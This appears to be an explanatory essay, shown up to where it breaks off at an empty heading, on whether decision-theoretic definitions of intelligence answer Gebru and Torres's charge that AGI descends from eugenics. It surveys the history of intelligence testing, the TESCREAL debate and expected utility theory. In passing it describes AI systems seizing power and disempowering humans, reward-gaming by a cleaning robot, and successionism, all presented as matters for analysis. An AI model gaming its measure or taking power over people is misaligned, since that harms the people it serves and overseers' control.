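# Does defining intelligence as goal achievement answer the charge that AGI is a eugenic idea?

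## Eugenics, intelligence tests and the argument about AI risk

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means, roughly, a machine that can perform across many domains at about human level or above, and several large companies aim to build one. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres charge that the outlook behind this aim is eugenic. They write in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, from Gebru's research institute DAIR, that it is "rooted in the Anglo-American eugenics tradition of the twentieth century". One reply is that people who argue that AI is dangerous take their notion of intelligence from decision theory, the formal study of choice, where it means success at achieving goals and implies no judgement about anyone's worth.

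### Galton's programme

Eugenics was a programme for improving a population by encouraging some people to have children and discouraging or preventing others from doing so. The English statistician Francis Galton coined the word in 1883. He wanted "a brief word to express the science of improving stock", a science that would give "the more suitable races or strains of blood" a better chance of prevailing over the rest. His follower Karl Pearson reprints the footnote containing this definition in *Life of Francis Galton*.

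Intelligence was close to the centre of eugenics from the start. In *Hereditary Genius* (1869), Galton had already argued that mental ability is inherited and decides how far people get in life. The philosopher Stephen Cave (2020) recounts in *The Problem with Intelligence* that Galton believed the poor were poor because they were intellectually inferior, and that they should therefore have fewer children. Cave adds that the word "intelligence" was uncommon in English until the late nineteenth century, and that it came into wide use alongside eugenic thinking.

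Governments acted on these ideas. Indiana passed the first compulsory sterilisation law in 1907, and by the 1930s more than 30 American states had one. States sterilised more than 60,000 people under these laws, according to *Eugenics*, a timeline from the US National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI). The Supreme Court upheld Virginia's law by eight votes to one in Buck v. Bell (1927). Carrie Buck, the young woman in the case, had borne a child after a relative raped her, and the state had committed her to an institution as "feebleminded". Nazi Germany forcibly sterilised at least 400,000 people and killed at least 70,000 adults and 5,200 children in the name of euthanasia, according to NHGRI's *Eugenics and Scientific Racism*.

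To call someone "feebleminded" was to judge their intelligence. In the early years officials had no agreed method for doing this, and psychologists offered them one.

### Binet's test and Terman's

Galton's own attempts to measure intelligence had failed. He assumed that sharp senses went with a sharp mind, so in the 1880s he measured eyesight, hearing and breathing capacity. The American psychologist James McKeen Cattell took up the method. Henry Minton (1998) explains in his introduction to Binet's 1905 paper that by 1901 Cattell and his students had found no relation between sensory scores and academic grades, and psychologists largely gave up the approach.

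The method that lasted came from the French psychologist Alfred Binet, who was working on a different problem. In 1904 the minister of public instruction appointed him to a commission on Paris schoolchildren who could not keep up, and the commission needed a way to find those who should have special teaching. With the physician Théodore Simon, Binet put together thirty short tests in rough order of difficulty. In one of the easiest, the examiner shows the child a piece of chocolate and a cube of white wood, to see whether the child can tell by sight which is food. In the hardest, the child has to explain the difference between words such as "boredom" and "weariness".

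In *New Methods for the Diagnosis of the Intellectual Level of Subnormals*, Binet (1905) set narrow limits on what a test result meant. When testing a child, examiners had "nothing to do either with his past history or with his future". They were not to ask whether the child's difficulty was inborn or acquired, and Binet left open whether it was curable.

Cave is a little generous in writing that Binet did not design the test for fine gradations or rankings. Binet denied that intelligence can be measured like a length, but he called his scale "a classification, a hierarchy among diverse intelligences", and he expected it to show whether one child stood above another and by how many degrees. So the 1905 test, though made to get help to children, already ordered people by ability. Binet's paper contains no theory that this order is innate and permanent, and no view about who should have children.

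Lewis Terman, a psychologist at Stanford, supplied both. He published a revised and expanded version of the test, the Stanford-Binet, in 1916. In *The Uses of Intelligence Tests*, the opening chapter of the book that presented it, Terman (1916) wrote of vast differences in "original mental endowment". He held that about 2 per cent of schoolchildren would never get past the level of an average child of 11 or 12. He wrote that testing would bring tens of thousands of such people under the "surveillance and protection of society" and result in "curtailing the reproduction of feeble-mindedness". He also had a more generous use in mind, finding gifted children whom poverty or bad schooling had held back. But he predicted, in a passage that Cave quotes, that experiments would find "enormously significant racial differences in general intelligence".

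Terman's chapter uses an argument about crime to tie test scores to moral standing. Morality, he wrote, requires the ability to foresee the consequences of one's acts and the self-restraint to act accordingly, which is impossible without foresight. He concluded that people of low intelligence cannot be reliably good, though intelligence does not guarantee goodness, and that "all feeble-minded are at least potential criminals". Some of his evidence was very thin. He conceded that nobody had given mental tests to the 564 prostitutes in a Chicago study, but still thought it "reasonably certain" that half or more were feeble-minded, apparently because few had got beyond the fifth grade. With this argument Terman moved from ranking people by ability at some tasks to a hierarchy of persons, which ranks them by worth, rights or entitlement to rule.

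### The Army tests

During the First World War, the psychologist Robert Yerkes persuaded the US Army to let his team test recruits in groups. Men who could read English took a written test called Alpha, and the others took a pictorial one called Beta. Cave puts the total at 1.75 million men. According to Behavioral Scientist's *Psychologists Go to War*, around half scored at or below the level that psychologists then labelled "moron". This result might have led the testers to doubt their tests.

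Carl Brigham, a Princeton psychologist who later created the SAT, the American college entrance test, used the Army data in *A Study of American Intelligence* (1923) to rank the "Nordic" group at the top and Black Americans at the bottom, with "Alpine" and "Mediterranean" Europeans in between. But Nautilus' *The Creator of the SAT Was an Infamous Eugenicist* points out that immigrants who had lived longer in the United States scored higher, as one would expect if the tests partly measured familiarity with English and American life. Brigham instead attributed the pattern to race, claiming that the more recent immigrants came from less intelligent groups.

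In 1924 Congress passed the Johnson-Reed Act, which set quotas on immigration from southern and eastern Europe and barred Asian immigrants. According to NHGRI, testimony by the eugenicist Harry Laughlin played a key part in its passage, and Cave counts Brigham's work among the influences on the stricter laws of the period. Brigham later admitted that his whole analysis of inherited racial difference was baseless. He disowned the book in 1930, according to an encyclopaedia entry reproduced in the blog post *From Wikipedia* (2014).

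Many scientists turned against eugenics in the 1930s, and Nazi policy discredited it further with the public. State sterilisation laws lasted longer, and Oregon repealed the last of them in 1983. In 1994, *The Bell Curve*, by Richard Herrnstein and Charles Murray, brought claims about race, heredity and test scores back into wide public debate.

### IQ and g

Psychometrics, the branch of psychology that measures mental traits by tests, has left two terms that recur in the dispute over AGI.

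IQ, the intelligence quotient, grew out of Binet and Simon's 1908 revision, which sorted the tests by age. A test belonged at the six-year level if at least three quarters of six-year-olds passed it. A six-year-old who did as well as the average eight-year-old had a "mental level" of eight, which American translators turned into a "mental age". The German psychologist William Stern coined the term IQ for the ratio of mental age to actual age, and Terman multiplied the ratio by 100, which gives the six-year-old in this example an IQ of about 133 (8 ÷ 6 × 100). Testers now usually compare people with others of their own age and set the average at 100. Both methods give a person's position relative to other people, so an IQ is closer to a rank than to an absolute measurement.

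The other term is g, the general factor. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests look as different as a vocabulary test and a visual puzzle. The British psychologist Charles Spearman devised a statistical procedure for estimating g, a single hidden factor behind these correlations. Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li (2023), in *Making Intelligence*, cite research that attributes up to nearly half of the variation in IQ scores to g.

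Psychologists disagree about whether g is a real property of minds or a convenient summary of test scores that reflects no single underlying property. Some have long worried that its nature changes with the tests used to estimate it. Cave takes no side, and holds that the history has loaded the word "intelligence" with values whether or not the science is valid. The defenders say that their notion of intelligence is not g. The argument about AGI therefore does not depend on settling the scientific standing of g.

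### AGI and the risk argument

AGI has no generally agreed definition. OpenAI's charter defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work" (quoted in Hendrix, *Should AGI Really Be the Goal of Artificial Intelligence Research?*, 2025). DeepMind has written of "more general and capable problem-solving systems" (quoted in *Unsocial Intelligence*, 2024). Gebru and Torres describe "an imagined system with more intelligence than anything we have ever seen" (abstract reproduced by the Center for Genetics and Society).

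These definitions describe different machines. OpenAI's concerns paid work and doesn't use the word "intelligence", while Gebru and Torres describe something beyond any human being, which other writers would call superintelligence. Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* says that AGI, at its simplest, is shorthand for a machine that equals or surpasses humans in intelligence, but this leaves "intelligence" undefined. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) adds that researchers also disagree about the goals and risks of AGI and about the scientific standing of claims made for it. Someone who calls AGI a eugenic idea may therefore mean something different by "AGI" than the company that says it is building it.

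The argument that such machines are dangerous also comes in many versions. In an influential 2014 newspaper article, which Cave quotes, Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark, Stuart Russell and Frank Wilczek warned that success in creating AI would be the biggest event in human history and "might also be the last, unless we learn how to avoid the risks". The reasoning behind such warnings has roughly three steps, reconstructed here in wording that is not any one author's.

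1. Machines may become far more capable than people across a wide range of tasks.
2. Capability does not bring good goals. A very capable machine may pursue ends that its makers did not intend.
3. Capability brings power. Machines that are much better than people at getting what they pursue could disempower or kill us if we stood in the way.

Step 1 is a forecast, and one can reject it without any view about eugenics. A general form of step 2 is called the orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. Step 2 reverses the eugenicists' view less than it seems to. Terman called moral judgement "a function of intelligence", but he thought intelligence was only necessary for morality, not sufficient, and he said outright that there are many intelligent criminals. Step 2 denies only that intelligence is sufficient. The risk argument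 does, however, leave out any suggestion that the less capable party is morally worse.

Step 3 is a prediction about what machines could do, and it implies nothing about who ought to rule. Still, Cave suspects that people in the West so readily fear being enslaved by intelligent machines partly because of the old doctrine that superior minds are natural masters, which he traces to Aristotle.

The three steps use "capable" where most writers would use "intelligent". Much of the defence depends on whether the argument still works with that substitution.

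### Two kinds of descent

A genealogy here is an account of where a concept came from and what people have used it for, offered as a reason to trust or distrust it. Gebru and Torres offer one for AGI, and the defenders answer with another that traces the concept through decision theory. Before comparing the two, we need to ask what is supposed to have descended from what.

A definition and the movement that uses it can have very different origins. A definition descends from an earlier one if it takes its content from there, as shown by citations, formulas and borrowed wording. A movement descends from an earlier one through its members, organisations, money and aims, which can be traced in membership lists, letters and accounts. In intelligence testing, for example, Terman took his test from Binet, whose 1905 paper had no eugenic purpose, but took his hopes for it from the tradition of Galton,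 whose own tests had failed.

Gebru and Torres could likewise be right about the movement behind AGI even if their opponents are right about the definition of intelligence. Transhumanism, the project of using technology to overcome human biological limits, is one of the ideologies that Gebru and Torres place behind the pursuit of AGI. According to Globaia's summary of their paper, the word dates from 1957 and the organised movement from the late 1980s. The biologist Julian Huxley, who popularised the word, was a leading member of the British Eugenics Society. If some of the people who worry about AI risk came to the subject through transhumanism, that is evidence about the movement's origins, but it doesn't show where they got their definition of intelligence. A definition taken wholly from decision theory also wouldn't show what the people using it hope to bring about.

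## What the critics claim

The charge that AGI is a eugenic idea contains at least five claims. No critic sets them out as a list, so this breakdown is a reconstruction:

1. Descent: the movements behind AGI grew out of eugenics by way of transhumanism.
2. Attitudes: people in those movements still hold eugenic views.
3. Aim: trying to create a superior being is itself a eugenic project.
4. Concept: "general intelligence" is a device for ranking people, which AI researchers took from race science.
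5. Ranking: any single ranking of minds reproduces the old hierarchy, wherever the ranking came from.

One can accept some of these claims and reject others. The decision-theoretic defence is about what "intelligence" means, so it can directly address only the claims about the concept and about ranking. Gebru and Torres rely mostly on the other three.

### Gebru and Torres's paper

Their 2024 paper starts from the question "What ideologies are driving the race to attempt to build AGI?" According to Anuja Jaiswal's summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, they answer it using the writings of leading figures in the movement to build AGI, investigative reporting on projects and on the money that connects organisations, and work by historians and other scholars on the background of eugenics and transhumanism.

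The critics divide eugenics into two waves. The first began with Galton and declined in the 1970s. It included positive eugenics, which encouraged births, and negative eugenics, which prevented them. The second wave came in the 1990s, when genetic engineering and biotechnology seemed to offer a way to improve people within a single generation. In Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, a public dialogue between the two authors, Torres said the waves differ mainly in method.

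Gebru and Torres hold that the second wave continues in seven overlapping ideologies, which they abbreviate as TESCREAL. Torres calls transhumanism the "backbone". Extropianism, its first organised form, gathered around Max More's Extropy Institute in the early 1990s. Singularitarians expect a machine to improve itself until it far surpasses us. Modern cosmists, above all the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, want to colonise space and re-engineer the universe. Rationalists, whose community was founded by the AI writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, try to reason better. Effective altruists try to do as much good as possible with their resources, and longtermists give great weight to the far future.

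The paper ascribes four properties to the bundle:

- Common roots and overlapping communities. All seven ideologies "have a common genealogy going back to first-wave eugenics", and many people belong to several of them.
- An eschatology, meaning a doctrine about the ultimate fate of humanity. AGI will bring either paradise or doom.
- Discriminatory attitudes, including an emphasis on IQ that Gebru and Torres trace to the first eugenicists.
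- Influence. Jaiswal reports that wealthy backers such as Elon Musk, Peter Thiel and Dustin Moskovitz have, on the authors' account, together put tens of billions of dollars into the bundle.

Many movements have had rich patrons and hopes of paradise, so the link to eugenics must come from the shared roots and the attitudes.

Gebru and Torres spend much of the paper on objections that do not depend on eugenics, so a reader who finds the history unconvincing would still have to answer them. They argue that engineers can test a system built for a specific job, but that nobody can design adequate tests for a system meant to do everything. They add that building such systems uses enormous resources, harms marginalised groups and lets companies present themselves as guardians of humanity while avoiding responsibility for present damage.

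### Descent through transhumanism

The claim about descent has two links, from eugenics to transhumanism and from transhumanism to AGI. On the first, Torres points out that twentieth-century eugenicists developed transhumanism, and calls it "uncontroversially" a version of eugenics. This version is usually called "liberal eugenics" because it leaves the choice to individuals and parents, whereas the older kind relied on the state. Torres thinks that in practice it would restrict freedom too.

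The critics' evidence for the second link is mostly about particular people. Gebru said in the Truthdig dialogue that she had not seen a direct connection until she read Goertzel, who co-wrote what she calls the first book on AGI (2007) and also wrote a cosmist manifesto. Torres's example is the philosopher Nick Bostrom, a transhumanist who took part in the extropian movement in the 1990s and helped to found longtermism. Bostrom also directed an Oxford institute that for years shared offices with the Centre for Effective Altruism. Gebru also places Shane Legg in the bundle. Legg co-founded DeepMind and co-wrote one of the definitions of intelligence on which the defence relies.

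Most published replies have attacked the idea that the seven ideologies belong together. One of the best known is *Conspiracy Theories, Left Futurism, and the Attack on TESCREAL*, by James Hughes, who directs the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, and the researcher Eli Sennesh. They were still making the case in Bungacast's *Are We Living in Fast Times?* (2025). They accept some of the criticisms of these ideologies and of Silicon Valley's elites, but they think Gebru and Torres have connected the ideologies into a conspiracy theory and ignored each philosophy's progressive wing.

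"Conspiracy theory" is too strong, because Gebru and Torres cite books, shared offices and donations, most of which nobody tried to hide. The point about progressive wings is better, because it shows that one can be a transhumanist without right-wing politics. But it isn't evidence against transhumanism's descent from eugenics, which also had progressive supporters, such as Galton's follower Karl Pearson, who called himself a socialist.

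In *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, Ozy Brennan grants that the acronym names a real set of assumptions, which many people in Silicon Valley share without noticing. Yudkowsky wants to halt AI research indefinitely, while the investor Marc Andreessen thinks that delaying it will lead to deaths. Yet both assume that human minds are not unique and that AI will largely decide the future. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, who share the premises of liberal democracy but disagree about most other things. Likewise, an effective altruist may worry about advanced AI without accepting transhumanism, and Brennan complains that Torres writes as though anyone who holds one of the beliefs holds the rest.

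David Wood offers himself as a counterexample in his Mindplex Magazine article *Against Contractionism*. In a section headed "I'm a T but not an L", he says he is a transhumanist who rejects longtermism because he wants technology to help people who are alive now. He objects to critics who find one member of a community saying something despicable and then attribute it to everybody.

Gebru and Torres partly answer this. According to Globaia's summary, they acknowledge that not everyone associated with these ideologies holds all the views in question, and that many people working on AI don't know how close they are to them. They claim that the ideologies drive the race to build AGI. Torres also recognizes that Yudkowsky and Andreessen disagree, but says they share much the same vision of the future and differ over how likely AGI is to kill everyone. That reading is fair to some of the people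 involved, but it doesn't fit the effective altruists Brennan has in mind, who believe the risk is real but don't share the vision.

On the evidence, TESCREAL names a real network of people, money and assumptions, but not a single ideology. This weakens any inference from one member's opinions to another's. It does much less to weaken the claim about descent, which requires only that the people who made AGI a goal took their ambition from transhumanism. Wood doesn't undermine that claim, because he rejects longtermism but keeps transhumanism, which he describes as an invitation to join "the next leap upward on life's grand evolutionary ladder". Brennan's essay doesn't discuss eugenics.

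A better objection comes from Gebru's own account. She says that Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who helped develop deep learning, the technique current AI systems depend on, were not in the bundle. She also says that the field merged with the bundle only when companies such as DeepMind and OpenAI hired deep learning researchers. If so, the ambition to build AGI may come largely from transhumanists while most of the technical work behind it does not, and the claim that AGI descends from eugenics would be true at most of the ambition.

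*Exploring the Anti-TESCREAL Ideology*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, applies the critics' method of tracing a view's ancestry to the critics themselves. It notes that the debate has mostly been about whether the parts of the bundle belong together, and argues that the critics' own talk of secular religion and end times echoes theological and political writing of the early and middle twentieth century. If a suspicious ancestry were enough to refute a view, the critics' own view would be in doubt too.

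### How much weight can Julian Huxley carry?

The link from eugenics to transhumanism depends heavily on Huxley. The historian Ingrid Dunér gives the fullest account of his part in it in *Julian Huxley, Evolutionism and the History of Transhumanism* (2025). Dunér writes that in February 1951 Huxley sketched what he called a new religion for the future and named it Transhumanism. He used the sketch in a lecture that year and in a book of essays in 1957. Because he thought of it as a religion, his sketch gives some support to Gebru and Torres's claim that the bundle works like one.

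Huxley was certainly a eugenicist. Globaia says he was president of the Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962, so he was committed to eugenics and transhumanism at the same time. Even IEET's *The Fork on the Road for Homo Futura*, published by Hughes's own institute, says outright that he was a eugenicist, though it adds that he rejected fixed racial distinctions and valued eugenics because he thought human beings could change. The website Seen & Unseen starts with a 1962 London meeting called "Man and His Future", where Huxley was a leading figure, and concludes that transhumanism is "just eugenics in a new guise".

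But Huxley described transhumanism broadly in the early 1950s. *Julian Huxley*, a page on Wood's blog, quotes him describing it as "humanity attempting to overcome its limitations and arrive at fuller fruition". He counted both social and individual development as "processes of self-transformation". This description would cover better schools as well as selective breeding.

It is harder to establish whether the later movement got its ideas from Huxley. Dunér calls the history "contested". The movement she labels transhumanism 2.0 took shape from the mid-1970s, and its members typically don't refer to Huxley at length. Her working hypothesis is that his vision carried over into theirs, and she sets out to support it by comparing the ideas. Philosophy Now's *A Philosophical History of Transhumanism* credits Max More with the modern, technological sense of the word. Bostrom, in *A History of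 Transhumanist Thought*, points to older sources, including the eighteenth-century French physician La Mettrie, who described man as a collection of springs, and Darwin, whose work made it plausible that present-day humans are an early phase in evolution. Bostrom has an interest in giving the movement a respectable ancestry, but his line of descent and the one through Huxley could both be right, since ideas often have several sources.

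Dunér also says that artificial intelligence is mostly outside the scope of her study. So even if an argument linking Huxley to More succeeded, the link between transhumanism and AGI would still depend on the careers of people like Goertzel and Bostrom.

Huxley's example therefore shows that one prominent eugenicist saw transhumanism as a natural extension of his views, but not that later transhumanists inherited a programme of controlling who has children. Torres also argues that the two ideas are similar in content, since transhumanists want better human beings and some would use genetic selection to get them. This argument doesn't depend on Huxley. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), for example, discusses raising human intelligence by selecting embryos. Whether that is eugenics depends partly on how the word is defined. Embryo selection influences which children are born, as eugenics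 did, but parents would decide for themselves. That difference matters more to people who think eugenics was wrong because it was coercive than to people who think it was wrong because it graded human lives.

### Do eugenic attitudes persist?

DAIR says on its page about the paper that racism, xenophobia, classism, ableism and sexism "remain widespread within the movement to build AGI". Torres, a former longtermist, began by writing an article that catalogued the worst examples they could find. Torres mentions in the Truthdig dialogue that several leading longtermists have approvingly cited Charles Murray, co-author of *The Bell Curve*. They also mention *Should the Baby Live?*, a 1980s book in which the philosopher Peter Singer, an important influence on effective altruism, defended infanticide for some disabled newborns. Singer's argument is relevant to how some effective altruists value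 disabled lives, but he isn't building AGI.

A catalogue can prove that such views exist in a community, and even that leading members hold them, but not how common they are. Torres says that once you start looking for these attitudes they "pop up everywhere", but someone who searched for discriminatory remarks in academic philosophy or the oil industry would find them too. Showing that eugenic attitudes are unusually common among people who want AGI would require a survey, or at least the same search in a comparable group, and neither side has offered one.

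Some of the evidence in *The AI Con* (2025), by the linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna, comes closer to eugenics in Galton's sense, because it concerns who has children. *Foolhardy at best, and deceptive and dangerous at worst*, an excerpt from the book, reports that Musk has called population collapse a bigger risk to civilisation than global warming. He has also said that wealth, education and secularism are associated with low birth rates. Andreessen suggested on a podcast that elites in "developed societies" should have more children. Bender and Hanna read this as positive eugenics. Andreessen's remark fits that reading if he thinks the children of elites would be better by birth. Musk's remark about population collapse doesn't mention any group, and "the 'right' humans" is Bender and Hanna's interpretation of whom he means.

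Silva and Oduro (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, extend the charge to AI safety, the research field that tries to prevent harm from very capable systems. They collected the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers from ten conferences between 2020 and 2025 and used language models to sort them. Safety papers grew from 0.5 to 6.4 per cent of the total. Of the 2,182 safety papers, 8 mentioned race and none made it central. Only 11 per cent of them mentioned harms that affect society directly, compared with 78 per cent of the papers on AI ethics.

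The method accounts for part of this gap. Silva and Oduro assigned each paper to exactly one class, and their definition of AI ethics included research on discrimination while their definition of safety did not. A paper mainly about racial bias would therefore almost automatically have counted as ethics. They acknowledge this and call the definitions their main design decision. Even so, 8 papers out of 2,182 is very few, and supports the complaint that safety researchers pay little attention to racial harm. Silva and Oduro attribute this neglect to the field's eugenic roots, but there are more ordinary explanations, such as a division of labour between two fields, and counting abstracts can't show which explanation is correct.

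### A superior being

Torres's account of how transhumanism grew out of eugenics also explains why the aim of building AGI might itself be eugenic. Early eugenicists wanted to perfect the human stock. Some then asked why they should stop there if selective breeding or new technology could produce a "superior post-human species". Gebru sees the same ambition in Goertzel, who she says wants AGI because he wants to create post-humans. In their paper, she and Torres describe a "quest to create a superior being akin to a machine-god".

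On the narrow definition, building a machine can't be eugenics because it doesn't affect who has children. The critics' claim needs a wider definition. One possible reconstruction is that a project is eugenic if it aims to replace or surpass the existing population with a better kind of being and treats the existing population as inferior stock. In that sense, the charge fits some people well. Wood describes, but rejects, what he calls successionism, the view that we should welcome superintelligent AI taking over from humanity whatever happens to the humans.

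The claim about the aim fits other people badly. A company that wants software to do paid work may want a tool and have no view about better beings. Somebody who accepts the three-step argument about AI risk may hope that nobody ever builds AGI. Gebru would answer that utopia and apocalypse are "two sides of the same coin", because those who warn of a bad AGI usually want a good one and want to build it themselves. This is true of several founders of AI companies, but it isn't part of the risk argument. Judging the claim therefore requires looking at what each builder hopes AGI will do.

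No definition of intelligence can answer that, or the claims about descent and attitudes. Gebru says she came to the paper to discuss how eugenics influenced the AGI movement's reasons for wanting AGI and its hopes for what AGI would do. Citing decision theory in reply does not address that influence.

### General intelligence as race science

Bender and Hanna criticize the concept of AGI itself. They argue that it depends on a notion of general intelligence that has no accepted definition, and that the search for general intelligence in people has served for more than a century to justify inequalities of race, gender and class. Their main evidence about AI is that a Microsoft paper on GPT-4 at first took its definition of intelligence from a letter defending *The Bell Curve*. They conclude that talk of intelligence, in people or machines, is "race science all the way down".

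Bender (2026) repeats the claim more briefly in an encyclopaedia article, *Artificial Intelligence*. She writes that general definitions of AI tend to fail because they rely either on vague comparisons with people or on the idea of human intelligence. She calls human intelligence an ill-defined concept "based on race science" and on the belief that a single number can represent someone's cognitive abilities, citing the biologist Stephen Jay Gould's 1981 critique of intelligence testing. Silva and Oduro similarly claim that the TESCREAL movements rely on "first-wave eugenicist conceptions of IQ and intelligence", but they offer no evidence of their own.

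"All the way down" is a universal claim, so one definition of machine intelligence that doesn't derive from IQ or g would refute it. Bender's version is more cautious, but it too would fail for a definition that doesn't rely on human intelligence. Binet's original test already shows that the history of testing is less uniform than the slogan implies. Defenders who appeal to decision theory still have to show that the goal-based definitions have a separate source. It also matters how far people who build AGI use those definitions. If researchers define intelligence one way in formal papers but otherwise think of it as IQ, Bender and Hanna could be largely right about the practice despite being wrong about the definition.

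### Ranking without race science

Another sentence in Bender and Hanna's excerpt suggests an argument that would hold even if the idea of AGI had no eugenic origins. They write that talk of superintelligence treats intelligence as something measurable, "by which people (and machines) can be ranked". Their objection here is to the ranking itself. Bender comes close to the same point when she describes the ideologies that Gebru and Torres study. In her reading, these ideologies rank people by inherited intelligence, and AGI is supposed to surpass even those at the top.

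Neither text applies this to a goal-based definition. Nor does any published critic seem to have aimed it at optimization power, Yudkowsky's measure of how small a target an agent hits among the possible outcomes, judged by the agent's own preferences. The strongest version of the argument is therefore a reconstruction:

1. A measure of success at achieving goals applies to any agent, so it applies to people as well as machines.
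2. If it gives every agent a score on one scale, it puts people in order from less to more intelligent.
3. In societies that already hand out respect, jobs and authority according to intelligence, people will treat this order as an order of worth.
4. So the definition does the work that IQ did for eugenicists, even if its inventors never read a line of psychometrics.

A defender can't answer this argument by pointing to decision theory as the definition's source, because the source isn't part of the argument. The reply that the definition doesn't measure anyone's worth is relevant, but it shows only that the step from ability to worth isn't part of the definition. The third premise is a claim about society, that people will take the step anyway. Premises 1 and 2 can also be challenged. A formula that compares agents in theory may be impossible to apply to actual people, or may rank them differently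 depending on which goals and situations one counts.

The table sets out where the goal-based defence makes contact with the charge.

| Claim | Who makes it | Main evidence or reasoning | Does the goal-based defence bear on it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Descent: the movements come from eugenics through transhumanism | Gebru and Torres; Seen & Unseen for the first link | Huxley's role; the careers of Goertzel and Bostrom; shared institutions and funding | No. It concerns the origin of a definition |
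| Attitudes: eugenic views persist | Gebru and Torres; Bender and Hanna | Citations of Murray; remarks about IQ and birth rates | No. People can hold such views under any definition |
| Aim: creating a superior being is eugenic | Gebru and Torres | Transhumanist hopes for post-humans; Goertzel's writings | No. The definition leaves open why anyone builds AGI |
| Concept: general intelligence comes from race science | Bender and Hanna; Bender | The history of IQ and g; one Microsoft paper's citation | Yes, if the definitions have a separate source and AGI researchers actually use them |
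| Ranking: any single scale of minds reproduces the hierarchy | Reconstruction, from hints in Bender and Hanna and Bender | A measure that covers all agents also orders people | Partly. A separate source is no answer, but the gap between ability and worth may be |

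## How the goal-based definitions work

Under all the definitions behind the defence, an agent, meaning anything that chooses between actions, is intelligent to the extent that it achieves its goals, whatever they are. The definitions differ in how success is judged, and only some produce a numerical score. Most borrow from expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice, which is not itself a theory of intelligence.

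### Expected utility

Suppose you would rather go on holiday to Cardiff than Bangkok, and to Bangkok than Amsterdam. That order doesn't show whether you like Bangkok almost as much as Cardiff or barely more than Amsterdam. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) uses this example to explain how to find out, using a lottery ticket that wins a trip to Cardiff with some probability and a trip to Amsterdam otherwise. You adjust the chance of Cardiff until you would be equally happy with the ticket or a guaranteed trip to Bangkok. If that chance is three quarters, Bangkok has a utility of 0.75 on a scale where Amsterdam is 0 and Cardiff is 1.

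In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern worked out when this method is legitimate. Their theorem puts four conditions on an agent's preferences between lotteries, where a lottery is any list of outcomes with their probabilities:

- Completeness: given any two lotteries, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: if the agent likes B at least as much as A, and C at least as much as B, it likes C at least as much as A.
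- Continuity: if B comes between A and C in the agent's ranking, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Independence: if the agent prefers A to B, it also prefers a ticket with some chance of A to a ticket with the same chance of B, provided the two tickets are otherwise identical.

When preferences meet all four conditions, one can give every outcome a number u, its utility, such that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility:

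EU(L) = p₁u(O₁) + p₂u(O₂) + … + pₙu(Oₙ)

Here O₁ to Oₙ are the possible outcomes of lottery L, and p₁ to pₙ are their probabilities. Abram Demski, who wrote the Alignment Forum's entry on the theorem, sums it up as "best-average-case decision making".

If you value Cardiff at 1, Bangkok at 0.75 and Amsterdam at 0, a lottery with an even chance of Cardiff or Amsterdam has an expected utility of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5. A second lottery, with an 80 per cent chance of Bangkok and a 20 per cent chance of Amsterdam, has an expected utility of 0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.6, so the second is the better choice for you. For a traveller with exactly the opposite tastes, who values Amsterdam at 1, Bangkok at 0.25 and Cardiff at 0, the first is better, by 0.5 to 0.4. Both choices are rational under the theory.

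The numbers 0 and 1 were arbitrary. If Amsterdam gets 1 and Cardiff gets 5 instead, Bangkok gets 4, the two lotteries come to 3 and 3.4, and every choice stays the same. The theorem doesn't determine the zero point or the unit of utility, much as the same temperatures can be given in Celsius or Fahrenheit. Utilities therefore can't be compared between people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that two travellers may have identical preferences even though one would love Cardiff and the other finds it only the least bad option.

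The usual argument for transitivity is that people who violate it can lose money by their own choices. Suppose you are willing to swap A for B and B for C, but you strictly prefer A to C. You start with A, swap it for B, swap B for C, and then pay a dollar to get A back. You are back where you started but a dollar poorer, and your preferences allow the same trades again. Completeness is harder to defend, because it isn't obvious that a rational person must be able to compare two more people learning to read with two more people reaching sixty.

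The theorem derives utilities from an agent's preferences, which can be anything as long as they are consistent, and it doesn't rank agents. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, von Neumann and Morgenstern treated the probabilities as objective chances, while many other theorists treat them as the agent's own degrees of belief. If they are degrees of belief, someone with wildly mistaken beliefs can maximise expected utility perfectly and still fail at everything. A definition of intelligence therefore has to add some measure of how well the agent actually does, or could expect to do.

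### Rational agents and means-ends reasoning

Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, first published in 1995, describes AI as the study of rational agents. From the actions available to it, a rational agent picks the one it expects to score best on a given performance measure, based on what it has perceived so far and the knowledge it started with. A vacuum-cleaning robot, for instance, might earn a point for each clean square of floor at each time step.

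The designer chooses the performance measure and can choose a bad one. If a cleaning robot earns points for the amount of dirt it sucks up, it can score well by dumping the dirt back on the floor and sucking it up again. That robot is rational in Russell and Norvig's sense. They also distinguish rationality from success, since a rational agent can fail because of an accident that its evidence gave it no reason to expect.

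Russell and Norvig use the word "rational". Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, prefers "intelligence", by which he means "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general". His reason comes from the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares normally about his future pains and pleasures, except any that will fall on a Tuesday. The man would choose agony on a Tuesday over a mild ache on any other day. Parfit thought this irrational. Bostrom takes no side, but says the man could still plan impeccably and could therefore be highly intelligent.

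Bostrom wanted a word that didn't imply a judgement about which goals are sensible, partly because he was defending the orthogonality thesis, which treats intelligence and goals as independent. He chose "intelligence", which was probably the less loaded word among philosophers, though readers who know the history of mental testing may find the choice odd. His definition allows any goal. His example is a machine whose only goal is to count the grains of sand on the Philippine island of Boracay. He does not say how to measure intelligence numerically.

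### Universal intelligence

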